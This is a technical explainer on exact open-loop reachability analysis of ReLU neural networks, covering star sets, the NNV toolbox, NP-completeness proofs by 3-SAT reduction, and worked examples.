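# Open-loop reachability analysis of piecewise-linear neural networks and the NNV tool

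## Open-loop verification and the reachable set

Open-loop reachability analysis proves properties of a trained neural network. It computes the set of all outputs the network can produce from a given set of inputs, then checks whether any of them lies in a region an engineer has declared unsafe. The method suits networks built from piecewise-linear parts because their output sets can be described exactly as a finite collection of flat-sided shapes. NNV (Neural Network Verification), a MATLAB toolbox developed mainly at Vanderbilt University, implements exact and approximate forms of this computation. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) presents its latest version.

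Open-loop verification analyzes the network alone, as a function from inputs to outputs. Closed-loop verification analyzes the network together with the system it controls, over many time steps. In the cruise-control example in *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the network sets a car's acceleration every tenth of a second, the acceleration changes the distance to the car ahead, and the new distance affects the network's next output. An open-loop proof covers only one pass through the network, so it does not by itself establish how the car behaves over time.

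### A function that is affine on pieces

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers without cycles. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With L layers and no activation after the last, the network computes

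f(x) = W_L ReLU( … ReLU(W₁x + b₁) … ) + b_L

Training fixes the weights and biases. Verification begins afterwards and treats them as constants.

Multiplying by a matrix and adding a vector is an affine map. ReLU is not affine, but it has only two modes. A neuron is active and outputs its input when that input is positive, and it is inactive and outputs zero when the input is negative. Each mode is linear, so fixing the mode of every neuron makes the whole network a single affine map, y = Mx + d. The inputs that produce a given pattern of modes are those that satisfy one linear inequality per neuron. Since n neurons have at most 2ⁿ patterns, the input space divides into finitely many regions, with one affine map on each.

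Regions of this kind are polytopes. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2019) define a polytope as an intersection of half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In the plane, a bounded polytope is a polygon without dents, such as a triangle or a rectangle. In three dimensions, it could be a cube or a pyramid. The same definition works for sets of images with thousands of pixels.

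### Safety as an empty intersection

A verification problem consists of a network f, an input set X and an unsafe set U of outputs. The reachable set is

f(X) = { f(x) : x ∈ X }

and the network is safe for this specification exactly when f(X) ∩ U = ∅. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, stated the problem in this form, with X and the safe region both given as unions of polytopes. Liu and colleagues write the same condition as an implication: if x lies in X, then f(x) lies in an allowed set Y. Taking U to be everything outside Y turns one version into the other.

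Classifier robustness fits this scheme. A classifier outputs one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. It is robust at an input x₀ if every input within a distance ε of x₀ receives the same label as x₀. If ε limits the change in each coordinate separately, X is a box centred on x₀. U contains every output in which some other label scores at least as high as the label of x₀, so it is a union of half-spaces, one for each other label. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the files of the field's annual competition encode robustness in the same way, as a disjunction in which any of the other classes wins.

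A classifier with two inputs, two ReLUs and two labels, A and B, is small enough to verify by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y_A = h₁, y_B = h₂ + 2

At x₀ = (2, 3) the scores are 5 for A and 2 for B, so the label is A. Let ε = 1. Then X is the square with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 2 and 4, and U is the half-plane where y_B ≥ y_A. Over this square x₁ + x₂ runs from 3 to 7, so the first neuron is always active. The second neuron's input, x₁ − x₂, runs from −3 to 1. It takes both signs, which makes the neuron unstable, and the line x₁ = x₂ cuts the square into two pieces:

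- Where x₁ ≤ x₂, the scores (y_A, y_B) are (x₁ + x₂, 2). This piece maps onto the line segment from (3, 2) to (7, 2).
- Where x₁ ≥ x₂, a small triangle in one corner of the square, the scores are (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ + 2). This piece maps onto the triangle with corners (4, 2), (6, 2) and (5, 3).

The reachable set is the union of these two sets, a triangle resting on a segment that extends past it on both sides. A's score exceeds B's by at least 1 throughout the set, with the smallest margin at (3, 2). The set does not touch U, which proves robustness for ε = 1. For ε = 1.75, the proof fails because the network is not robust. The larger square contains the input (0.25, 1.25), which scores 1.5 for A and 2 for B.

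The range of x₁ − x₂ was easy to find because X was a square. Over a general polytope, finding each end of the range is a linear program (LP), which means maximising or minimising a linear function under linear inequalities. Geometrically, this is like sliding a flat sheet across the polytope until it is about to leave. The optimum is where the sheet last touches the polytope, which always includes a corner if the polytope is bounded. Standard solvers do this quickly even with many variables. Solving one LP for the minimum and one for the maximum gives the exact range of a neuron's input over a polytope, which shows whether the neuron is unstable there.

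### Why testing cannot prove safety

A test set can contain only finitely many of the infinitely many inputs in X. Suppose an engineer requires that y_B never exceed 2.9 in the example with ε = 1. The network violates this requirement, since y_B reaches 3 at the corner (3, 2) of the square. But the violating inputs fill only 1/800 of the square's area, so a hundred random tests would miss all of them about 88 per cent of the time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *Reluplex* about networks for aircraft collision avoidance. They call the 1.5 million simulated encounters run in earlier certification work insufficient to show that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour.

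Samples can support a proof if there is a bound on how much the output can change between them. MaxSens, one of the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues, divides the input set into small cells and bounds how fast the output can change within each. The number of cells grows very quickly with input dimension, so the method scales poorly. Sampling can also disprove the property, since a single input x in X with f(x) in U is a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network once.

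### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means that f(X) does not intersect U, "violated" means that it does, and "unknown" means that the verifier could not establish either.

A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with "proved" or "violated". Computing f(X) exactly gives both properties, at least in exact arithmetic. Many faster methods compute an over-approximation, a set that contains f(X) and possibly other points. If this set does not intersect U, neither does f(X), and the network is proved safe. If it does intersect U, the intersection may contain only points that the network never outputs, so these methods are sound but incomplete. When the over-approximation intersects U, NNV, as Tran and colleagues describe it, runs the network on chosen inputs to search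 for a counterexample and returns "unknown" if it finds none.

Definitions of soundness and completeness vary. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, call an algorithm sound if all its answers are correct and complete if it always terminates. Liu and colleagues apply soundness only to the answer "holds". For them, a complete algorithm never answers "unknown" and never falsely reports a violation, and termination is a separate property.

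One reason to single out piecewise-linear networks is that they have complete verification algorithms, which always reach the right answer. Verifying these networks is NP-complete, so every known complete algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. For networks that also use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, Isac and colleagues proved that the question of whether a complete algorithm exists is equivalent to a then-open problem about arithmetic with the exponential function, which Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s.

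The competition's scoring suggests how much the field values soundness. A correct "proved" or "violated" earns ten points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues require the tool reporting a violation to prove it with a valid counterexample.

The labels SAT and UNSAT are not used consistently in the literature. A specification file usually describes a counterexample, and the verifier checks whether one exists, so UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means "proved" and SAT (satisfiable) means "violated". The competition uses this convention, and so do Katz and colleagues. The text of the 2020 tool paper by Tran and colleagues reverses it, defining SAT as safe and UNSAT as unsafe, but the paper's results table follows the usual convention. For one property, the table lists 29 of 45 networks under UNSAT for NNV's approximate method, and the discussion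 counts those 29 as proved safe. The exact methods proved 42 of the 45 safe, but a reader who applied the text's definitions to the table would conclude that those 42 were unsafe.

### Two tasks called reachability

In computer science, reachability is traditionally the yes-or-no question of whether a system can get from its initial states to a certain other state. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) applies this question to networks, defining an output region O as reachable from an input set I if some x in I has f(x) in O. When O = U, this is the safety question.

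Their method turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values. Each ReLU, with input z and output h, receives one extra variable δ that is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities with a sufficiently large constant M:

h ≥ z, h ≤ z + Mδ, h ≥ 0, h ≤ M(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 0 forces h = z, the active mode. Setting δ = 1 forces h = 0 and allows only z ≤ 0, the inactive mode. Adding the inequalities for I and O completes the program, and Lomuscio and Maganti show that it has a solution if and only if O is reachable. They tested it on a small network trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. For a box of states in which the pole leans four to five degrees to the right, they checked whether the network's score for pushing right could fail to exceed its score for pushing left by 100. The solver found no solution, so this margin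 holds at every point of the box.

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues published the same year, answers the same kind of query but does so by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. It lets a candidate solution temporarily violate some of the ReLU equations, then repairs them one by one. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only for a neuron that repeatedly needs repair. In their experiments, they often had to split on only about a tenth of the neurons.

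In December 2017, Xiang and colleagues took up a different task, computing the whole of f(X). A ReLU layer turns a union of polytopes into another union of polytopes, so their algorithm can work through the network layer by layer. They applied it to a network with three inputs, two outputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons, all with random weights. For an input cube with sides of length 2, the reachable set was a union of 1,250 polytopes. As a check, they ran the network on 8,000 inputs from a grid, and every output fell inside the computed set.

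Isac and colleagues use "reachability" in a third sense, for the problem of finding the largest and smallest values of a single output over X. They show that any verification query built from linear conditions reduces to a problem of this kind.

One advantage of computing the whole reachable set, rather than only a yes-or-no answer, is that an engineer can reuse it to check other properties. The segment and triangle in the example above settle the robustness question, and they also show that y_A never falls below 3 and that y_B never exceeds 3. Each further property takes one more intersection test, whereas a solver such as Reluplex would need a new run. A new input set X, however, requires a new reachable set.

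Xiang and colleagues' network had two outputs, so they could plot all 1,250 pieces of its reachable set in the plane, and did. With more outputs, a plot has to project the set onto two or three of them.

When a property fails, the exact reachable set can be used to find every input that causes the failure. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues) proves this for the set representation that NNV mainly uses. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) finds these inputs by storing, with each piece of the output set, the part of X it came from. In the classifier above with ε = 1.75, a decision solver might return the single input (0.25, 1.25), while the exact method returns the whole triangle of inputs in that corner with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

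Computing the exact output set takes more computation than deciding whether a property holds. As Yang and colleagues point out, an exact method produces one output set for every linear region of the network inside X, whereas a decision solver can stop at the first counterexample and often rules out many regions at once. Xiang and colleagues' example, a network with 49 hidden neurons, took about 21 minutes on a personal computer without parallel computing. By then, Reluplex was already solving queries on collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs. Its queries for one property took about 11 minutes on average, though some for other properties ran for many hours.

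## Exact reachable sets by splitting on each ReLU

The exact algorithm carries a list of polytopes through the network, one layer at a time. The list begins with the input set X. At each layer, the algorithm applies the weights and bias to every polytope in the list, then applies the ReLUs one neuron at a time. Tran and colleagues call the operation for a single neuron stepReLU. For a polytope S that enters a layer of n neurons, the result is

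R = stepReLU_n( … stepReLU₂( stepReLU₁( W S + b ) ) … )

R is a list of polytopes and becomes the input of the next layer. An output layer without an activation function needs only the affine map.

### One neuron at a time

Let Z be the polytope W S + b, with points z = (z₁, …, z_n). To apply stepReLU to neuron i, the algorithm solves two LPs, which give the smallest value l and the largest value u of z_i over Z. The next step depends on their signs:

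- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active throughout Z, and Z stays as it is.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive throughout Z. The algorithm sets the i-th coordinate of every point to zero, which flattens Z onto the plane z_i = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. The algorithm cuts Z along z_i = 0, keeps the part with z_i ≥ 0 unchanged, and flattens the part with z_i ≤ 0.

An unstable neuron yields two sets because ReLU bends Z along the cut. For example, when ReLU is applied to the first coordinate of the line segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 2), the half from (0, 1) to (1, 2) stays in place. The other half moves onto the vertical axis, where it becomes the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The result has a corner at (0, 1). A polytope contains the segment between any two of its points, but this result does not contain the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 2), so no single polytope can describe it exactly.

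Other piecewise-linear functions work the same way with a different number of modes. NNV's exact analysis also covers satlin, which clips its input to the range from 0 to 1. Satlin has three modes, so one neuron can split a polytope into three pieces.

After a cut, the two pieces don't affect each other, so separate processor cores can work on them. With four cores, Xiang and colleagues reduced computing time for their network of 49 hidden neurons from 21 minutes to 12.

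### The union-of-polytopes theorem

If the input set of a ReLU network is a finite union of polytopes, then so is its reachable set. Xiang and colleagues proved this in 2017 by considering a whole layer at once. They write each pattern of active and inactive neurons as a list of ones and zeros, and put the list on the diagonal of a matrix P whose other entries are zero. With I as the identity matrix, the points of Z that have this pattern are those that satisfy

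P z ≥ 0 and (I − P) z ≤ 0

These are linear inequalities, so the points form a polytope, which may be empty. On this polytope, ReLU is the same as multiplication by P, which keeps the active coordinates and sets the others to zero. Multiplying a polytope by a matrix gives another polytope. (If the polytope is bounded, every corner of the image is the image of a corner.) A layer of n neurons therefore turns one polytope into at most 2ⁿ polytopes, and their union is exactly the layer's output set. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the network's output set is also a finite union of polytopes. Xiang, Tran and colleagues restated the theorem for a single layer in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) and used it to analyze networks that control other systems.

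The union contains every output of the network and no other points, which makes the method sound and complete in exact arithmetic.

### A two-neuron example

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Let X be the square [−1, 1]². The affine map sends it to a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2).

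Over the diamond, z₁ runs from −2 to 2, so the first neuron is unstable. StepReLU keeps the right half, a triangle with corners (0, 2), (0, −2) and (2, 0). It flattens the left half onto the vertical axis, which gives the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2).

The second neuron is unstable over both of these sets. The triangle splits into a smaller triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a lower part that flattens to the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The vertical segment splits into its upper half and a lower half that shrinks to the point (0, 0). The algorithm has now solved six LPs and holds four sets, one for each pattern:

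| Active neurons | Inputs | Set of (h₁, h₂) | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ | Triangle (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) | 2x₁ | 0 to 2 |
| First only | −x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ | Segment (0, 0) to (2, 0) | x₁ + x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| Second only | x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ −x₂ | Segment (0, 0) to (0, 2) | x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| Neither | x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ −x₁ | Point (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The reachable set is the union of the four ranges, the interval [0, 2]. The network outputs 2 at every input with x₁ = 1. Adding the neurons' separate maxima would give a looser upper bound of 4, because h₁ and h₂ each reach 2 but at different inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1).

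The two segments are sides of the triangle and the point is one of its corners, so the triangle alone would describe the set of hidden values. The algorithm does not check for such overlaps. Keeping all four sets takes some extra time but does not change the union.

Both papers on the theorem mistakenly omit the matrix P from the final formula for a mixed pattern, where some neurons are active and others are not, although the derivation a few lines earlier includes it. In the example, the printed formula gives h₂ = −2 and y = −2 for the input (−1, 1), but a ReLU's output is never negative, and the true value of y is 0. The test outputs in the 2017 experiment all fell inside the computed set, which suggests that the code includes P.

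### Counting the pieces

In the example, all 2² = 4 patterns occur. When a layer has many more neurons than inputs, most of its 2ⁿ patterns cannot occur. Each neuron in the first layer switches mode on a hyperplane in the input space, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. Three lines divide a two-dimensional input space into at most seven regions, so three neurons with two inputs can produce at most seven of their eight patterns.

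Let r(n, d) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can make in d dimensions. A new hyperplane adds one region for each existing region it passes through. The earlier hyperplanes divide the new one, which has d − 1 dimensions, into at most r(n − 1, d − 1) parts, so

r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1)

Starting from a single region when n = 0 or d = 0, this gives

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

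where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For 50 neurons and 5 inputs, the sum is 2,369,936, while 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. The first hidden layer of the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified has this shape. The restriction disappears when a layer has at least as many inputs as neurons, as it often does in image classifiers, because the sum is then 2ⁿ.

Only the hyperplanes of unstable neurons cut the input set X, so shrinking X usually reduces the number of pieces.

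These counts multiply across layers. Within one region of the first layer, the inputs to the second layer's neurons are again affine functions of x, so the second layer can cut that region into at most r(n, d) parts. For L layers of n neurons each, the bound is r(n, d)^L. With 5 inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, this is about 2 × 10³⁸.

Some deep networks do have exponentially many pieces. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, point to the sawtooth networks that earlier researchers used to show what depth adds. Each layer of such a network has two neurons, and together with the affine map that follows, it computes

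t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

On the interval from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Applying t to its own output gives two peaks, applying it again gives four, and k layers produce 2ᵏ linear pieces from 2k neurons. Ten layers, with 20 neurons in total, produce 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons with one input produces at most 21.

Xiang and colleagues tested a network with random weights, three inputs and seven layers of seven neurons. It produced far fewer polytopes than the bounds allow. The first layer produced 20, where r(7, 3) would allow 64. The final set had 1,250, while the bound for all seven layers is 64⁷, or about 4 × 10¹². Xiang and colleagues give a still looser bound of 2⁴⁹, which counts every activation pattern. But this is one small network, and trained networks may behave differently.

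### Why every complete method has a bad worst case

Verification is NP-complete, which limits every complete method. A large number of linear pieces does not by itself make verification hard, because a verifier does not have to list them.

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP problem is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Such an algorithm exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In neural network verification, the yes-or-no question is whether a counterexample exists.

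Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017 that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired a gap in both the proof of membership in NP and the proof of NP-hardness.

One half of the NP-completeness proof must show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as evidence. Sälzer and Lange objected that inputs are real numbers, and the proof did not rule out counterexamples with too many digits to write down in polynomial time. They instead used the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs as evidence. Fixing the pattern turns the network into linear equations and inequalities, and one LP then shows whether any input in X has that pattern and produces an output in U. This LP checks a single piece of the exact reachable set. If the number of ReLUs stays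 below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, because a computer can try every pattern. In an expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they supplied the missing bound on the size of the inputs and extended the result to all piecewise-linear activation functions.

The other half is to show that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Both proofs do this by translating 3-SAT formulas into networks in polynomial time, which is enough because 3-SAT is NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three variables or their negations. It is satisfiable if some choice of true and false values for the variables makes at least one part of every clause true.

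### From a 3-SAT formula to a network

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes a translation that needs only one hidden layer. The competition's sat_relu benchmark uses the same design. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Each clause becomes a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)

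A negated variable has the value 1 − x, and a clause holds when its three values add up to at least 1. The clause neurons are therefore

c₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)) = ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

c₂ = ReLU(1 − (1 − x₁) − (1 − x₂) − x₃) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1)

The first output is y₁ = 1 − c₁ − c₂. If every input is 0 or 1, y₁ equals 1 exactly when both clauses hold. At (1, 0, 0) both neurons output 0, so y₁ = 1 and the formula is satisfiable. At (0, 0, 1) the first clause fails and y₁ = 0.

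But the inputs can also take values in between. If every variable is ½, the values in any three-part clause add up to 1.5, so every clause neuron outputs 0 and every 3-SAT formula seems satisfiable. A second output prevents this:

y₂ = Σ ( ReLU(x_k) − ReLU(2x_k − 1) )

Each term equals x_k when x_k is below ½, and 1 − x_k otherwise. For x_k from 0 to 1, the term is zero at the ends and positive everywhere else. In the example, y₂ = 1.5 when every variable is ½.

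In the specification, X is the set of all inputs between 0 and 1, and U is the set of outputs with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network for a formula with v variables and c clauses has v inputs, c + 2v hidden neurons and two outputs, so the translation takes polynomial time. A complete verifier that always finished in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

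The gap in this half of the 2017 proof concerned the inputs between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added a part to the network for each variable, which computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε. They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, and stated that this forces x to be within ε of 0 or 1. In fact every x from 0 to 1 meets the requirement. At x = ½ the result is 0, so the construction would have made every formula look satisfiable. Katz and colleagues corrected this in an extended version in 2021.

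Sälzer and Lange also reduced the network to a single output. They replaced each term of y₂ with the distance between x_k and ½, which two ReLUs can compute, then subtracted the clause neurons from the sum of the distances. With v variables, the output is v/2 only if every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. They proved that verification stays NP-hard when the weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

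Sat_relu uses this theory to test verifiers for bugs. Ladner and colleagues describe it as 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables, so the correct verdict for each network is known in advance. The 2025 work explains how to generate such formulas without solving them. For a satisfiable formula, the generator picks truth values first, then adds only clauses they satisfy. For an unsatisfiable one, it starts from "x₁ and not x₁" and repeatedly replaces a clause with two longer copies, one with a new variable added and the other with its negation, which keeps the formula unsatisfiable.

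NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and these networks are built to be hard, so it does not show how long a verifier will need for a particular trained network. Katz and colleagues make this point about Reluplex by comparing it with SAT solvers, which often do well in practice despite having the same worst case.

For one hidden layer with a fixed number of inputs d, r(n, d) grows only as a power of n, so a computer can check every piece in polynomial time. With d fixed, the same holds for any fixed number of layers. This result doesn't cover the 3-SAT networks above, because their number of inputs grows with the formula.

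Bournez and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete even for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer, if the number of layers can grow. They encode all the truth values as one base-4 number, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. The layers extract the digits in turn and check the clauses. The encoding leaves a gap between the two digits because a ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump from one value to another. Another part of the network, two neurons wide, outputs zero only near the valid codes. Verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer. Its complexity is still open for two or three neurons per layer and arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1.

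### Polyhedra and their two descriptions

The first implementations of the exact method stored each set as a polyhedron. A program can store a polyhedron as a list of the inequalities that its points satisfy (the half-space description) or as a list of its corners (the vertex description).

Some of the operations StepReLU needs are easier with half-spaces and others with vertices. To cut a polytope along z_i = 0 using half-spaces, the program just adds one inequality to the list. To apply an affine map using vertices, it multiplies each vertex by W and adds b. With half-spaces, the affine map is simple only if W has an inverse. Otherwise the program has to eliminate variables, which can produce many new inequalities. Flattening a set onto z_i = 0 causes the same difficulty.

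Switching between the two descriptions takes a lot of computation because one can be far longer than the other. A box of 784-pixel images has 1,568 inequalities but 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. The list of inequalities can also be the longer one. The diamond in the two-neuron example has four corners and four sides, but its counterpart in d dimensions has 2d corners and 2ᵈ flat faces, each of which needs an inequality.

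Xiang and colleagues' 2017 implementation used the Multi-Parametric Toolbox, a MATLAB package for computing with polyhedra. Their algorithm is also inefficient because it goes through all 2ⁿ patterns for every polytope entering a layer and discards the empty ones. With seven neurons per layer, this is 128 patterns per polytope, but with 50 it would be about 10¹⁵. StepReLU avoids this by splitting only nonempty sets, so once a combination of modes proves impossible, it never considers the patterns that contain it.

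NNV's polyhedron method uses stepReLU, but it still timed out on most of the collision-avoidance networks in 2020, and Tran and colleagues left it out of their comparison. They attribute its slowness to the affine maps and the repeated conversions. NNV mainly uses star sets instead, for which both the affine map and the cut take little computation.

### Other exact methods

The face-lattice method of Yang and colleagues keeps the corners but also records which corners belong to which edges and faces. An affine map then only moves the corners. To cut a polytope, the program finds the edges that cross the cutting hyperplane and places new corners at the crossings, without converting to half-spaces. The record can grow very large as the number of inputs increases, so the method suits networks with few inputs.

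Region-by-region marching works in the input space. It starts from one input, finds which neurons are active, and computes the polytope of inputs with the same activation pattern. At each side of this polytope, some neuron switches between active and inactive, so crossing that side leads to a neighbouring region. The method repeats this until it has covered X. It can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, but it must visit every region to prove safety.

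Hybrid zonotopes describe the whole union with one set of linear equations instead of listing the pieces. Some variables in these equations can take only two values. Each unstable ReLU adds a few variables, so the description grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Checking whether the set touches U can still take exponential time, because the verifier has to solve a mixed-integer program.

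## Star sets and how they pass through a network

A star set describes a polytope using a set of coefficients that satisfy linear inequalities and an affine map that turns those coefficients into neuron values. Applying a layer's weights changes only the map, and cutting the set with a half-space changes only the inequalities. Neither operation needs the conversions between half-space and vertex representations that slow down computations with polyhedra.

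### Definition and operations

A star set has a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, v_m, and a list of linear inequalities on the coefficients α₁, …, α_m, which are called predicate variables:

Θ = { c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m : Pα ≤ q }

With the basis vectors as the columns of a matrix V, every point of the star has the form c + Vα. For a layer of n neurons, c has n entries and V has n rows. Each row of P, together with one entry of q, states one inequality. (This P has nothing to do with the activation-pattern matrix P in the union-of-polytopes theorem.)

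Tran and colleagues took the star representation from work on large linear systems, where a few simulations determine the behaviour from every point of a star because solutions can be added and scaled. The general definition allows any condition on α. When the condition is a set of linear inequalities, every star is a polytope, and every bounded polytope can be written as a star. NNV3 still builds on this definition. Tumlin and colleagues obtain its newer set types by letting the centre and basis vectors be images, videos or other arrays instead of vectors.

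The program writes an input polytope X as a star by setting c to zero and V to the identity matrix, and using the inequalities of X as the predicate Pα ≤ q. Each predicate variable then equals one input coordinate.

The operations follow from substituting x = c + Vα.

For an affine map,

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α

An affine map with weight matrix W and bias b takes a star set with centre c and basis matrix V to one with centre Wc + b and basis matrix WV. The predicate variables and their inequalities stay the same, and W doesn't need to be invertible. With 50 neurons in each of two successive layers and five predicate variables, computing WV takes 50 × 50 × 5 = 12,500 multiplications.

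For the intersection with a half-space Hx ≤ g,

H(c + Vα) ≤ g is the same as HVα ≤ g − Hc

The program therefore appends HV to P and g − Hc to q, and leaves c and V unchanged. Cutting at a neuron is simpler because the program only has to copy a row of V, reversing its signs when the condition is x_i ≥ 0. If V_i is the i-th row of V, x_i ≥ 0 becomes −V_i α ≤ c_i, and x_i ≤ 0 becomes V_i α ≤ −c_i.

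Two further operations need an LP. A star is empty exactly when no α satisfies Pα ≤ q, which an LP solver can decide with any objective. The range of neuron i is

l = c_i + min V_i α and u = c_i + max V_i α, subject to Pα ≤ q

These LPs have m variables regardless of the layer's width. For a network with five inputs, every LP in every layer has five variables, although each cut adds to the number of inequalities.

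### Stars compared with other representations

A half-space polytope can describe the same bounded sets as a star. Testing whether a point x belongs to the polytope only requires substituting x into the inequalities, whereas a star generally requires solving another LP to find a suitable α. Stars are still the better choice for exact reachability because they make affine maps easier to compute, and exact reachability needs many affine maps and few membership tests.

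A zonotope is a star whose predicate variables have only independent intervals as constraints, usually from −1 to 1. Its range needs no LP, because each variable can go to its own best end:

u = c_i + |V_i1| + … + |V_im|

and l is the same with minus signs. But a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre. The diamond in the two-neuron example is a zonotope, while the triangle left after the first cut isn't, so zonotopes can't represent the exact sets of a ReLU network.

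Constrained zonotopes also keep each variable between −1 and 1, but they allow linear equations among the variables. This makes them as expressive as bounded stars. A cut then needs an extra variable. For α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1, the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 becomes

α₁ + α₂ = 1 + α₃, with −1 ≤ α₃ ≤ 1

Intersecting a star with a half-space adds one inequality and no variable. Hybrid zonotopes extend constrained zonotopes with two-valued variables. Zhang and Xu (2025) show in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* that one hybrid zonotope can represent a ReLU network exactly.

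| Representation | Bounded sets it can describe | Affine map | Half-space cut | Range of a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space polytope | Any polytope | Simple only if W has an inverse | One more inequality | LP |
| Zonotope | Some symmetric polytopes | Matrix product | Usually not a zonotope | Sum |
| Constrained zonotope | Any polytope | Matrix product | One more variable and equation | LP |
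| Star | Any polytope | Matrix product | One more inequality | LP |

### The exact ReLU step

On a star, the three cases of stepReLU come down to small changes in c, V and the constraints:

- If l ≥ 0, it returns the star unchanged.
- If u ≤ 0, it sets c_i and the whole row V_i to zero.
- If l < 0 < u, it returns two stars. The first keeps c and V and gains the inequality −V_i α ≤ c_i. The second gains V_i α ≤ −c_i, and has c_i and V_i set to zero.

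Flattening a star only overwrites one row, with no variables to eliminate.

In the two-neuron example, the input is the square [−1, 1]², the neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and y is the sum of their outputs. All the stars in the first split share the constraints −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1:

| Star | c | v₁ | v₂ | Additional constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input square | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | None |
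| After the affine map | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | None |
| First neuron active | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 |
| First neuron inactive | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 |

In the third row, the allowed coefficients form a triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The basis vectors map these corners to (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), which are the corners of the triangle that stepReLU produced with polytopes.

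The last row also has a triangle of coefficients, but both of its basis vectors lie on the vertical axis, so the set of neuron values is only a segment. The star still records the whole triangle of inputs that the network maps onto this segment, which a list of the segment's endpoints would omit.

The second neuron splits both stars along α₁ − α₂ = 0, which gives four stars. The output layer then adds the two rows of each basis matrix. When both neurons are active, for example, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) add up to (2, 0), so y = 2α₁.

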